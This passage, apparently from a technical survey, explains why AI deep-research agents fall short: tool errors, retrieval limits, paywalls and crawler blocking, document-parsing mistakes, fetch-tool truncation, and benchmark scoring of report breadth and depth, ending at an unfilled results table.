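On GAIA, only 27.9% of the steps were free of tool errors, but the model still answered 63.1% of the questions correctly. A task took 42 steps on average, so about 12 were free of tool errors, which may well be enough for many of the questions. About three quarters of the errors were choices of the wrong tool, and an agent can easily recover from those. In one trace, an agent pasted the address of a page on a US Navy history site into Google search instead of opening the page. This wasted a step, but the agent still had the address and could fetch the page next. Some of the errors may have done no harm, since a search with a less suitable tool can still return something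 useful.

BrowseComp has the opposite pattern, with 75.1% of steps free of tool errors but only 17.0% of answers correct. A well-formed search for the wrong thing counts as error-free, so the percentage of error-free steps measures how well a model operates its tools, which has little to do with whether it is getting closer to the answer.

Current models do much better than these two. Huawei's *SearchArt* (2026) presents a 27-billion-parameter model, about the same size as MiroThinker-30B, that scores 70.1% on BrowseComp. The share of each type of mistake has probably changed too. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 suggest that newer models still have trouble stopping at the right time, but one test involved a shop, the other used a deliberately broken search tool, and neither involved writing a report.

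### Weak search engines and weak agents

When an agent misses a document on the live web, the search engine may have failed to return it, or the agent may have failed to search for it. Chen and colleagues could separate these causes because they kept the documents fixed and changed only the search engine. For two models, they also skipped the search and supplied all the evidence.

| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | All evidence supplied |
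|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | – |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% |

A better search engine raised every model's score and more than doubled that of Claude Opus 4. GPT-4.1 could answer nearly all the questions once it had the evidence, so its score of 35.4% reflects trouble finding documents rather than understanding them.

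The search engine alone does not explain the 58-point gap. With the same engine and documents, GPT-5 found 79% of the evidence and GPT-4.1 only 37%. GPT-5 searched about 22 times per question, GPT-4.1 about nine times, and Qwen3-32B less than once, although it was instructed to use the tool. The weaker agents could have found much of the evidence they missed by searching better or more persistently. Adding documents would not have helped them, since the collection already contained the evidence for every question.

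The same model can search much more or less depending on its reasoning setting. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B as the retriever, the open model gpt-oss-20B made 1.9 searches per question at its lowest setting and answered 13.4% correctly. At its highest setting, it made 23.9 searches per question and answered 34.6% correctly. The higher setting also lets the model reason more between searches, so the extra searches may not account for the whole improvement.

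When an agent stops searching depends partly on its harness, the program around the model. Vuong and colleagues repeated the test with a newer model, GPT-5.4, in three harnesses that searched the same index. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with the CORE harness and 84.7% with the harness of Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch. It searched 16.8 times per question with CORE but only 4.5 times with Tongyi's harness, which returned about 26,000 tokens per search, nearly eight times as many as CORE.

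A score of 94.9% leaves little room for improvement, so Vuong and colleagues also used larger collections. On 232 questions over six million Wikipedia articles, GPT-5.4 with CORE made 42 searches per question, found 57.9% of the relevant articles and answered 51.3% of the questions correctly. With Tongyi's harness, it answered 30.2% correctly. On a collection of 553 million web documents, it answered 68.4% correctly with CORE, but that test has only 57 questions, which its makers kept because they could verify every step of the answer in the collection. Question difficulty therefore seems to matter at least as much as collection size.

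## What agents cannot reach on the open web

In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the document collection held the evidence for every question. The open web gives no such guarantee. Suppose a ninth study of free buses exists, in addition to the eight in the earlier example. An agent could miss it for five reasons:

| Cause | What the agent gets | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The search service has not indexed it | No result, whatever the query | The search company, or a site that turns away its crawler |
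| It sits behind a form or login | An empty form or a login page | The site's owner |
| It sits behind a paywall | The title and abstract | The publisher |
| The site refuses automated visitors | An error message, although a person can read the page | The site's owner, or a company that filters its traffic |
| Nobody published it | Nothing | Whoever holds it |

An agent that searches longer may find another copy, such as a draft on an author's own page. If no other copy exists, more searching won't help.

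### Indexes, forms and paywalls

A search engine answers queries from an index of the text that its crawler (a program that visits pages automatically) has collected. An index can hold only part of a document. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, searched two services for the phrase "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. Web of Science, a subscription database that covers only titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results, while Google Scholar, which covers full texts, returned 183. Neither search can find the phrase in the older issues of the journal *Weather*, because the publisher offers those articles only as scanned images.

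Pages created by search forms are also hard to reach. A company register, for example, may create each results page when someone submits a search. The page has no fixed address for a crawler to find, and a fetch tool that accepts only addresses can't fill in the form. An agent that controls a browser can, but it would still need an account to get past a login. Some developers rule out logging in on principle. The research agent in *VeriTrace* (2026) does not access anything behind a login or paywall.

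Paywalls matter most for scholarly articles, and the share that is free to read varies widely by field. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) cites shares above 80% in astronomy and tropical medicine, about 50 to 55% in biomedical research and computational biology, and below 10% in pharmacy and chemical engineering. The underlying studies date from 2018 to 2022, so today's shares are probably higher. The paper concludes that an agent restricted to free articles may miss about half of the relevant literature, depending on the field. The agent can usually still read the abstracts, but they rarely contain enough detail to judge a study's methods. Wong and colleagues also list dependence on open-access data among the limits of current medical agents.

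Unpublished work is the simplest case. Much industrial research is private, and Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) accept in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that it may rightly stay that way. An agent can read this research only if its owner provides it.

### What a library login changes

Al Kalbani and colleagues also tested how much access matters. They started from a list of 102 peer-reviewed articles that mention the Spanish plume, which an earlier review had compiled by hand. Two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, had to find as many of the articles as possible. Each ran the same prompt twice, once with browser cookies cleared and once after a researcher had signed in to the University of Manchester's subscriptions.

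| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| All articles (102), without login | 42 | 15 |
| All articles (102), with login | 82 | 79 |
| Articles on Wiley's platform (62), without login | 21 | 12 |
| Articles on Wiley's platform (62), with login | 53 | 53 |

With the login, recall rose from 41% to 80% for Codex and from 15% to 77% for Claude Code. Codex's recall was almost three times Claude Code's without the login but nearly equal with it, so the initial gap mostly reflected which websites let each agent in. The test covered one topic and ran each agent once per condition, but chance is unlikely to explain differences this large.

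The login gave the agents subscriptions and also got them past websites that had been blocking them, and the test can't separate these two effects. But a paywall can't explain why Claude Code found none of the 11 American Meteorological Society articles on the list without the login. The society makes its articles free after a year, and all 11 were older than that. Its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests but let Codex in, and Codex found eight of the articles without the login.

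The agents also could not search Web of Science without the university's subscription. Google Scholar blocked Codex with a CAPTCHA and cut off Claude Code after 15 results. Even with the university login, each agent missed at least 20 articles, and Claude Code found only 39% of the articles published before 2000.

### How a site turns agents away

A site states its wishes in robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address that crawlers are supposed to read before anything else. A short one might look like this:

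```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /admin/
```

The first group of rules disallows the whole site for OpenAI's GPTBot, and the second disallows only the administration pages for every other crawler. A crawler follows the group that names it and ignores the general one (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026, *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*).

OpenAI's GPTBot collects training data, OAI-SearchBot builds a search index, and ChatGPT-User opens a page when a user's request calls for it. Disallowing OAI-SearchBot is a request to be left out of that index. A site that disallows ChatGPT-User may still appear in search results, but an agent that respects the rule won't open its pages. Disallowing only GPTBot affects neither search nor page visits, though future models may retain less of the site's content.

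A robots.txt file is only a request, which bots can ignore. TollBit, which tracks AI bots on publishers' sites, found that ChatGPT-User opened disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in robots.txt, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. TollBit counts every such visit as a bypass, whether or not the bot's operator has promised to follow robots.txt.

A server can enforce a refusal by checking a visiting program's stated name or network address and returning an error instead of the page. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) tested this in *Is Misinformation More Open?* by sending requests under the names of AI crawlers. Two names associated with Anthropic were refused by 16.9% of the reputable news sites they tested, and fewer than half of those sites had a matching rule in robots.txt. Surveys of robots.txt therefore miss some refusals, and they also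 include some rules that bots ignore.

Many sites leave bot filtering to Cloudflare, whose network handles their traffic before it reaches them. Cloudflare (2026) sorts AI bots into three categories: Search, Training and Agent. The Agent category covers bots that fetch pages in real time for a chatbot's user. In July 2026, Cloudflare announced that, from September 15, sites joining its network would by default block Training and Agent bots on pages with advertisements. A site's owner may therefore block research agents without having considered them.

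Cloudflare's July plan could also have affected ordinary search. Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and training, and Cloudflare intended to block all three on sites that refused training. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company instead added a setting that lets these crawlers index a site but asks them not to train on it. The stricter Block setting now shuts them out completely, so an owner who chooses it may also remove the site from the search results that agents and people rely on.

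### How many sites refuse

The best-known figures concern GPTBot. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found in September 2025 that 25.2% of the thousand most visited websites disallowed it. Since GPTBot collects training data, this overstates what a research agent loses. Sites disallow fetchers that act for a user less often:

| Websites | Disallow a training crawler | Disallow a fetcher acting for a user |
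|---|---|---|
| Top million, September 2025 (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | 10.6% (GPTBot) | 6.5% (ChatGPT-User) |
| Reputable news, 2025 (Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues) | over 50% (GPTBot) | 40–50% (ChatGPT-User) |
| Startups, October 2026 (Mehri and colleagues) | 3.2% (any of seven) | 0.9% (any of four) |

The type of site matters more than the average refusal rate. An agent researching software products will meet few refusals, while one that needs good journalism may meet many.

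The share of reputable news sites that disallowed at least one AI bot rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025, but it may have levelled off since. TechnologyChecker, a little-known site that analyses Cloudflare's data, reports that the main change in the year to September 2026 was more rules explicitly allowing AI bots. This is weak evidence, because its latest snapshot covers only 4,242 files. Rijo cites Cloudflare's own figures, which show that 17% of Cloudflare customers' sites block AI training and under 1% block search.

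Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) gives a higher estimate, reporting that nearly four in ten of 11,100 landing pages effectively block AI crawlers. Only 12.7% block them by name, and another 27.2% have a rule against all bots. Zyte sells web-scraping services, and its total is hard to reconcile with the 10.6% figure for GPTBot across the top million sites. Zyte may have sampled different sites or counted general rules differently.

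Access also depends on who developed the agent. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, among others, allowed OpenAI's crawlers but disallowed its competitors' crawlers, which they attribute to licensing agreements. Two equally capable agents could therefore write different reports because their developers have different agreements with publishers.

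### Empty pages from popular sites

Some failures are unrelated to whether a publisher allows access. *Needle in the Web* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, December 2025) tested agents on 663 questions that asked them to find a web page from a vague description, such as someone might give of a half-remembered article. The target pages came from seven websites, including Wikipedia, CNN and the research archive arXiv.

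All three open-source agents in the test, Search-R1, DeepResearcher and CognitiveKernel-Pro, frequently got empty responses or error messages instead of full pages, even on CNN and arXiv. The researchers blame simplistic text extraction. Search-R1 and DeepResearcher used basic Python libraries that download a page's code but don't run its scripts, so a page that loads its text by script can come back almost empty. That can't be the whole explanation, because CognitiveKernel-Pro used an automated browser and had the same trouble. Some of the sites may have recognised it as a bot.

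The pages were accessible. The researchers had built the questions from articles they scraped from the same sites with Firecrawl. Human experts also found the right page within 15 minutes for about four in five questions in a sample of 84.

It's unclear how much the failed fetches lowered the scores. Search-R1 and DeepResearcher found 31% and 33% of the pages, about the same as the 30% to 33% that the three commercial systems found with their own search tools. CognitiveKernel-Pro found only 12%, but it also tended to reject correct pages that didn't contain the question's exact wording. Websites also blocked MiroThinker-30B at hundreds of steps in the traces that Yu and colleagues examined.

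### Publishers' reasons and paid access

Publishers that depend on advertising or subscriptions need people to visit their pages. Search engines copy those pages but send readers back. Tsuchimoto (2026), in *AIエージェントがウェブの「主役」になる時代 Cloudflareが描く、コンテンツに対価が回る新しいインターネット*, reports that OpenAI's crawlers visit 1,100 times for every reader the company refers to a site, and Anthropic's 42,000 times. These ratios probably include crawling for training, so they are a poor measure of what research agents do. But an agent that opens twelve pages about free buses and gives its user a finished report creates the same problem on a small scale, because each publisher gets a visit that no advertiser will pay for and may get no human reader.

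AI traffic is also growing. According to Digiday, TollBit counted one AI bot visit for every 50 human visits in the second quarter of 2025 and one for every 31 in the fourth. Many scrapers pose as human visitors. Sites that respond with stricter checks will probably block some agents that identify themselves as bots.

Charging for access is one possible compromise. With the x402 protocol, a server answers a request with a price instead of the page. The program pays, repeats the request and receives the content. In July, Cloudflare opened a waiting list for a service that uses x402 to charge for any web page, dataset or software tool. Payment is in stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency (Lohe, 2026, *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*). In August, the company announced wallets for agents, extending paid access beyond crawlers (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets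 That Pay For What They Access*). According to *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (Constantin, 2026), it also plans to pay publishers when their content shapes an AI answer.

If agents had to pay for pages, they would have to judge from a title and snippet whether each one is worth its price. In the bus example, the most useful document had a snippet with almost no information, while the newspaper's snippet had a clear but misleading figure. An agent trying to save money might well buy the newspaper's page instead of the more useful document.

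Gusev and Bernal Neira argue for free access. They ran groups of agents on theoretical research and found that literature the agents couldn't reach contributed nothing. Nobody could build on its results, and any open problems it described stayed open. They accept that research can be private, but object to papers they call "public in name only", which count as part of the public record but are paywalled or closed to machines.

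Their argument is strongest for journal articles, whose authors want other researchers to build on their work and usually earn nothing from sales. It is weaker for newspapers, which pay for reporting with income from the visits that agents replace. If a reader already has a subscription, a simpler option is to let the agent use it, as the Manchester test shows.

### What agents read instead

Suppose the city's website had blocked the agent in the bus example. The agent would probably have opened the newspaper article instead and reported that car traffic fell by 10%, although the city had measured a 3% fall. The citation would have been accurate, because the newspaper does print the 10% figure, but readers could not have told from the report that a better source existed.

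Direct measurements of this substitution are hard to find. A good test would give the same agent the same questions with and without access, then compare the sources it cites and the conclusions it reaches. Al Kalbani and colleagues came close with their paired runs, but they counted the articles the agents found, not what replaced the missing ones.

Indirect evidence suggests that the sources agents can still open are often less reliable. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallowed at least one AI bot, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Suppose a search returns eight reputable news pages and two unreliable ones, and the agent obeys robots.txt. If 45% of the reputable sites and 5% of the unreliable ones disallow it, the agent can open an average of 4.4 reputable pages and 1.9 unreliable ones. The unreliable share rises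 from 20% to about 30% before the agent evaluates any of the pages. The agent could still discard the unreliable pages, but it would have fewer reputable pages to replace them with.

Companies usually want agents to read their pages. Only three of the 569 startup websites that Mehri and colleagues examined disallowed an AI search crawler. (The researchers have a commercial interest in the subject because they run a company that measures visibility in AI answers.) An agent comparing software products may therefore be able to read every vendor's claims but not the independent reviews that test them.

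Access can also tilt the evidence towards recent work. In the Spanish plume searches by Al Kalbani and colleagues, five tools working without a controlled library login together found 78% of the articles that appeared in 2020 or later, but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* cites a review that claims paywalls skew the output of AI research tools towards less rigorous or outdated sources. Both could be true, since an agent may find many recent papers and still rely on an old summary of a paywalled one.

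Reading an abstract in place of the full article is harder to notice, because the citation looks the same either way. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), seven agents had to find older research articles on how calcium binds to a heart-muscle protein. About 37% of the real papers they cited were closed or behind a paywall. The agents may have read abstracts, found copies elsewhere or relied on other papers' descriptions, but a reference list alone doesn't show which. Even the best agent missed about half of the 19 articles on an expert-compiled list, and the researchers suggest that limited access may have contributed.

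Al Kalbani and colleagues advise researchers to check an agent's search record to see where and why websites blocked it. Few readers will do this for every report. The trace already records each failed fetch, so the harness could end each report with a list of the pages the agent failed to open.

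## Turning web pages and PDFs into usable text

When a site allows an agent's request, the fetch tool receives a file that a parser has to convert into text. The parser can lose a passage, mix up the order of sentences or put a number under the wrong heading. The model usually receives only the parser's output, so it often can't detect these errors.

### What a parser has to do

A web page arrives as HTML, the code a browser uses to display it. Besides the article, the HTML contains menus, advertisements, cookie notices and scripts. A parser is designed to keep the main text and discard the rest, for example by selecting blocks with many words and few links. This rule can also discard a table of figures or a correction in a side box.

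PDFs are harder because the format is meant for human readers, not machines, as *ChunkNorris* (2026) points out. A typical PDF records which characters to print and where, but not which of them form a sentence or a table row. The parser therefore has to find the layout (headings, columns, tables, footnotes) and then the reading order. If it reads straight across a two-column page, it joins lines from the left column to lines from the right. A scan contains only a picture of the text, so the parser also needs optical character recognition (OCR) to identify the letters.

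Parsers need to preserve the structure of tables and formulas as well as their characters. They often write tables in HTML, which records the rows, the cells and how many columns each cell spans. For formulas they use LaTeX, a notation that distinguishes x² from x2. Charts would ideally become tables of data, but according to *ParseBench* (2026), most parsers skip them or return only the loose words and numbers printed on them.

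### Three kinds of parser

Rule-based parsers use fixed code and no model. *CLEAR* (Ordoumpozanis and Papakostas, 2026) tested one that finds headings from the PDF's table of contents or, if there is none, from font size. Such parsers are fast and need little compute, but they work poorly on documents that don't follow the expected conventions.

Pipelines divide the work among specialised steps, such as finding the layout, recognising the text and rebuilding the tables. An early mistake carries through to the end. If the layout step draws the box around a table too narrowly, the table step never receives the last column.

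A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can read a picture of the page and write out its contents directly. Some of these models specialise in documents, and others, such as Claude and Gemini, are general. Vision-language models can also write things that aren't on the page. Ordoumpozanis and Papakostas used the small general model Qwen3.5-4B to describe charts, and with some prompts it invented values or repeated the same sentence many times.

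They also compared Qwen3.5-4B with MinerU, a specialised parser, on 30 tables from medical articles. With output limited to 2,048 tokens, Qwen3.5-4B failed completely on nine tables, mostly because it reached the limit before finishing. Doubling the limit reduced the failures to three, but the model still merged and split cells wrongly. MinerU failed completely on one table, but scored 75.4% on tables with merged cells or similar complications, compared with 87.5% on simple ones.

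A much larger comparison favours general models, at least on damaged pages. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) presents PureDocBench, a set of 1,475 pages that each exist in three versions: clean, digitally degraded, and captured under real conditions such as a phone photo of a printout. The researchers tested 58 models and measured how many points out of 100 each type lost relative to the clean pages:

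| Type | Models | Loss on digitally degraded pages | Loss on real captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipelines and other multi-stage parsers | 13 | 5.2 | 14.2 |
| Specialised models that read the whole page | 19 | 4.1 | 13.0 |
| General vision-language models | 26 | 1.8 | 9.3 |

General models also had the best average scores for formulas and tables, while specialised whole-page models did best on text and reading order. Larger models did not always score much higher. MinerU2.5-Pro, with 1.2 billion parameters, scored 70.07 across the three versions, while Kimi K2.6, with a trillion, scored 70.10.

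### How a shifted cell becomes a false claim

Suppose the city's evaluation of free buses contains this table, with two columns of results:

| District | Car traffic | Bus trips |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | −5% | +31% |
| Harbour | | +14% |
| Whole city | −3% | +22% |

The city didn't count cars in the Harbour district, so that cell is empty. A parser that looks only for printed text finds two items in the row and writes two cells:

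```
<tr><td>Harbour</td><td>+14%</td></tr>
```

HTML fills the columns in order, so +14% shifts one column to the left, under "Car traffic". The agent then reports that car traffic in the Harbour district rose by 14% and cites the evaluation. The citation leads to the right document, and a reader in a hurry will find the figure in the right table and row. The agent might also explain the increase, perhaps by suggesting that drivers avoided the centre.

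Similar errors occur in real documents. In one PureDocBench case, a page listed three scores for a company's environmental, social and governance record. The parser Logics-Parsing-v2 left out the label "Social" and its 25% weight but kept all three scores and the neighbouring labels. A model given this output would have no reliable way to match the scores to the labels.

### Parsing tests and their latest scores

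The most widely used public test of page parsing is OmniDocBench, according to *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026). Version 1.6 has 1,651 PDF pages of ten document types. The overall score is

Overall = [100 × (1 − text edit distance) + formula score + table score] / 3

The text edit distance is roughly the share of characters that would have to change to match the correct text. The formula score compares characters in the formulas, and the table score compares tables as trees of rows and cells. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) notes that reading order gets a separate score that doesn't count towards the total.

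The best parsers score close to the maximum. In October, *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) reported a score of 96.96. A month earlier, *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) reported 96.83 for its own parser and 96.87 for TeleOCR. Scores from different versions of the test aren't comparable, according to *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026).

Such scores don't carry over to other pages. PureDocBench uses the same formula, and TeleOCR scored 87.16 on its clean pages and 69.08 on the real captures. PureDocBench's pages may be harder. But the researchers had language models write them from scratch to reduce overlap with training data, so parsers may also have learned to handle the kinds of pages in OmniDocBench.

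The formula also gives little weight to errors that change a fact. One wrong digit on a page of 3,000 characters lowers the text score by 0.03 points and the overall score by 0.01. In the Harbour example, the table has 17 elements (the table, four rows and 12 cells) and the parser omitted one, so the table would still score about 94%.

A different test, olmOCR-bench, runs 7,010 pass-or-fail checks on 1,403 pages, including old scans, multi-column pages and long passages of small print. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) reports a score of 90.5 for its model on the three categories with tables and formulas, 0.3 points ahead of the next best. A cosmetic mistake can count as much as a wrong number, since either can fail a check.

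Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParseBench-2*, try to score errors by their consequences. For most kinds of content, a page's score is

S = min(m, c)

where m measures how much of the content the parser recovered, and c starts at 1 and falls with each detected error according to its severity. An error that could mislead a reader must cost at least ten points out of 100, however long the page is. Writing 1,250 as 1250 costs nothing. On one page, Mistral OCR 4.1 added a table of percentages that the document doesn't contain. The text metric of the first ParseBench scored this output at 98.6, the same as an output without the invented table. ParseBench-2 scored them at 58.7 and 100.

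Doulcet and colleagues tested 44 systems on 4,317 pages in November. These are some of the results:

| System | Overall | Text | Tables | Charts | Cost per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaParse (Agentic Plus) | 90.1 | 90.3 | 94.6 | 92.6 | $0.028 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.7 | 92.7 | 94.1 | 74.1 | $0.065 |
| LlamaParse (Cost Effective) | 84.6 | 85.5 | 87.2 | 73.1 | $0.004 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (low effort) | 84.2 | 89.7 | 92.8 | 68.2 | $0.027 |
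| Reducto | 83.9 | 81.9 | 84.9 | 89.1 | $0.030 |

LlamaIndex, the company behind the test, also makes LlamaParse, and its staff decided how severe each type of error is. Most of LlamaParse's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 comes from charts. Without them, LlamaParse would average 89.6 and Claude 88.0, and Claude reads plain text better. The best open-weight model scored 77.1 overall.

### From parsing errors to wrong answers

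A parsing error matters to an agent's user only if it changes the report. *OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026) measured how parsing errors affect short answers, using 133 questions about US Treasury Bulletins. The archive's 89,000 pages span almost a century, and the issues before 1996 are scans. One question asks for a linear regression on income tax receipts from 1929 to 1942, so a single misread number makes the answer wrong.

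Databricks researchers gave each agent either the original PDFs or text that the company's own parser had extracted. They also tested both formats with only the pages needed for each question, which removed most of the searching.

| Model | Whole archive, PDFs | Whole archive, parsed text | Needed pages, PDFs | Needed pages, parsed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 54.1% | 60.9% | 66.9% |
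| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% | 56.4% | 54.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1% | 29.3% | 39.1% | 46.6% |

Parsed text improved every result. For GPT-5.4, it helped about as much as giving the model the right pages. It also cut the average run on the whole archive from 31 minutes to 5 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 26 to 3 for Gemini.

These gains may be larger than a typical user would see. Databricks sells the parser, and the researchers removed the hidden text layer that many of the PDFs contained, so even the modern issues required OCR. But they had kept only questions that at least one of two earlier agents got wrong when using the same parser, which biases the test against the parser.

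A second experiment gave the same agent the output of three parsers. Averaged over the three models, it answered 50.4% of the questions correctly with Databricks' parser, 38.4% with the open-source Docling and 31.1% with the commercial unstructured.io. The agent and the documents were the same, so the 19-point gap between the highest and lowest scores comes from the parsers. Databricks' parser still made mistakes, including misread numbers, shifted or missing rows and columns, and lost footnotes.

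Parsing errors can also prevent a search from finding the right passage. *How Do Document Parsers Break?* (2026) compares disrupting a page's structure with erasing an area of the same size. Disrupting the structure hurt retrieval much more, with both parsers and both search methods tested. Answers also got worse with each of three answering models.

### Models that can read the page image

The agents in the Treasury experiment could have looked at the pages directly, but they all relied on OCR programs and other external tools. An agent's user may therefore get no benefit from its model's ability to read images.

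Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also gave the models the needed pages directly, without an agent. The PDFs no longer had a text layer, so the models had to read the pages as images. Replacing the PDFs with parsed text raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 36.1% to 57.1%, GPT-5.4's from 57.1% to 65.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 52.6% to 56.4%. Gemini's gain is only five questions and could be chance. With the PDFs, the models misread nested tables and old scans, and GPT-5.4 did about 15% worse on documents from the 1930s to 1970s than on later ones.

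Those models date from early 2026, and newer ones read pages better. Ordoumpozanis and Papakostas tested several newer models on research papers, using 19 questions that each required facts from two figures. The models received either the original PDF or a text version in which Qwen3.5-4B had described every figure. The text version did better in four of six comparisons with the same model and reasoning effort. With it, the open model Qwen 3.8 Flash improved from 75.4% to 87.7%. The text was also cheaper to process in all six comparisons, by a factor of 1.6 to 18.

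The questions probably favour the text version, because a program generated them from the figure descriptions. They are therefore unlikely to cover details that the descriptions missed. Nine of the 19 questions were also too easy to show any difference between the two formats, since every model answered them correctly every time.

Two questions failed only with the text version, because Qwen3.5-4B had misread the charts. In one, it gave the top of a stacked chart as the height of a single band. The three Claude models could correct this by opening the original image, and 56 of the 58 answers they gave after doing so were right. They gave 258 right answers and 26 wrong ones from the text alone. The best results therefore came from using both the text and the image, but a model has to detect that the description may be wrong or incomplete before it opens the image.

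Better parsing still changes results for models that can read images, though probably less than it did at the start of the year. Claude Opus 5.5's scores on ParseBench-2 suggest that a separate parser adds little beyond a lower cost on ordinary text and tables. It can still help a lot with charts and with smaller models. It may also still help with old scans, but the large gains there come from models that are now several generations old.

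### What the fetch tool leaves out

Even a perfectly parsed document may be too long for the model to read at once. Programs that search a collection usually cut each document into chunks and return only the best matches. If a table is headed "thousands of dollars" and the cut falls below the heading, the model may receive the figures without their unit. Cutting at section boundaries and repeating the heading in every chunk reduces this risk, but only if the parser has recognised the headings. On the 30 papers that Ordoumpozanis and Papakostas used, MinerU found most headings but gave only 55% of them the right level. A second model that repaired the hierarchy raised this to 96.5%.

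A cruder approach is to truncate the text. The tools in Opsahl-Ong and colleagues' own agent returned at most 25,000 characters at a time. At about 3,000 characters per page, that covers the first eight pages of a 100- or 200-page bulletin. Their agent could search inside a file and continue from a match, but an agent whose fetch tool returns only the beginning of a document cannot read the rest. Research papers begin with the abstract and introduction, so truncating them this way tends to remove the results tables and limitations section.

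Other fetch tools summarise the pages they retrieve. *DEEPPLANNER* (Fan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes one that DeepResearcher also uses. The research agent submits a page's address, and the tool adds the user's question and the search query. A separate browsing agent reads the first segment of the page, notes what is relevant to the query, and decides whether to read the next segment. The research agent receives only these notes, which saves a lot of space in its history.

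The notes can leave out a detail that turns out to matter later. In the bus example, a summary written for the agent's first query could easily have kept the 3% figure and dropped the brief mention of a second city. The agent would then never have searched for that city, and it couldn't have told from the notes that anything was missing.

It is hard to tell how often summaries omit needed passages without comparing them with the full pages. A harness can make those passages recoverable by storing the full text and letting the agent search it again, much as CORE does with its snippets.

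## Why reports cover much and analyse little

An agent can find the right documents, parse them correctly and still write a shallow report. A common complaint is that deep research reports are wide but shallow, and testing it requires a definition of shallow analysis. A report on free buses could fall short in four ways:

| Shortcoming | In the report on free buses |
|---|---|
| A missing link in a chain of related facts | It says that bus trips rose by 22% and car traffic fell by only 3%, but not that just one in ten new passengers used to drive |
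| An unresolved conflict | It prints the newspaper's 10% and the city's 3% without explaining the difference |
| No weighing of evidence | It treats a press release and a traffic count as equally reliable |
| No conclusion beyond the sources | It summarises eight cities but never says when free buses reduce traffic |

A judge can test for a missing link by checking whether the report mentions a particular fact. The other three shortcomings concern reasoning, which is harder to score, so there is less evidence about them.

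### Facts arranged in a tree

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses facts from Wikipedia to measure missing links. The team chose 48 starting articles, including those on the Hugo Award, the Cray-1 computer and the Treaty of Waitangi, with two from each of 24 subject areas. From each article, they followed hyperlinks for up to three steps. Claude Opus 4.8 chose which to keep, 50 from the starting article and at most five from each later one, producing trees of about 1,500 articles each.

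A whole tree is too much for one report, so Claude selected three groups of ten branches from each tree, which gave 144 cases. For each case, it wrote a research question about the group's common theme and one rubric for every link. This produced 44,102 rubrics, or about 306 per case: ten on facts one step from the starting article, about 50 on facts two steps away, and about 246 on facts three steps away.

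One question is how the roguelike genre of video games developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s. A chain of three rubrics requires the report to say that the 1980 game *Rogue* gave the genre its name, that death in *Rogue* is permanent, and that players get around permanent death by restoring saved files. The agent is given only the question, not the rubrics. The report by OpenAI's o3 Deep Research covered all three points in this chain, but it omitted a point from another branch, the use of seed values to generate large game worlds.

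Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the reports, and a partly met rubric counted as unmet. Its grades agreed closely with those of human reviewers on 3,695 rubric decisions (a macro-F1 of 0.893, where 1 is perfect agreement).

### Breadth and depth on a small tree

Let x be 1 if the report covers a link and 0 if it doesn't. For a link with nothing below it, the breadth score B and the depth score D both equal x. For every other link,

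B = 0.6x + 0.4b

D = 0.25x + 0.75cd

In the breadth formula, b is the plain average of the breadth scores one level down. The depth formula uses a ranked average, d, which gives the highest score one level down a weight of 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. The factor c is 1 if the report covers the link and 0.75 if it doesn't, so a gap in the chain reduces the credit for everything below it. The report's breadth is the plain average over its branches, and its depth is the ranked average. The overall score is the square root of their product.

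Suppose the free-bus question had this tree, with two branches instead of ten:

```
Free buses
  Car traffic                          covered
    What new passengers did before     covered
    Parking prices                     missed
  Funding                              missed
    Local taxes                        covered
    Lost fare income                   missed
```

| | Breadth | Depth |
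|---|---|---|
| Car traffic | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80 | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.667 = 0.75 |
| Funding | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.667 = 0.375 |
| Whole report | (0.80 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.50 | (0.75 + 0.5 × 0.375) / 1.5 = 0.625 |

The report covers three of the six links and scores 50% for breadth, 62.5% for depth and 55.9% overall.

These are some of the results for the 16 agents:

| Agent | Overall | Breadth | Depth | Words per report |
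|---|---|---|---|---|
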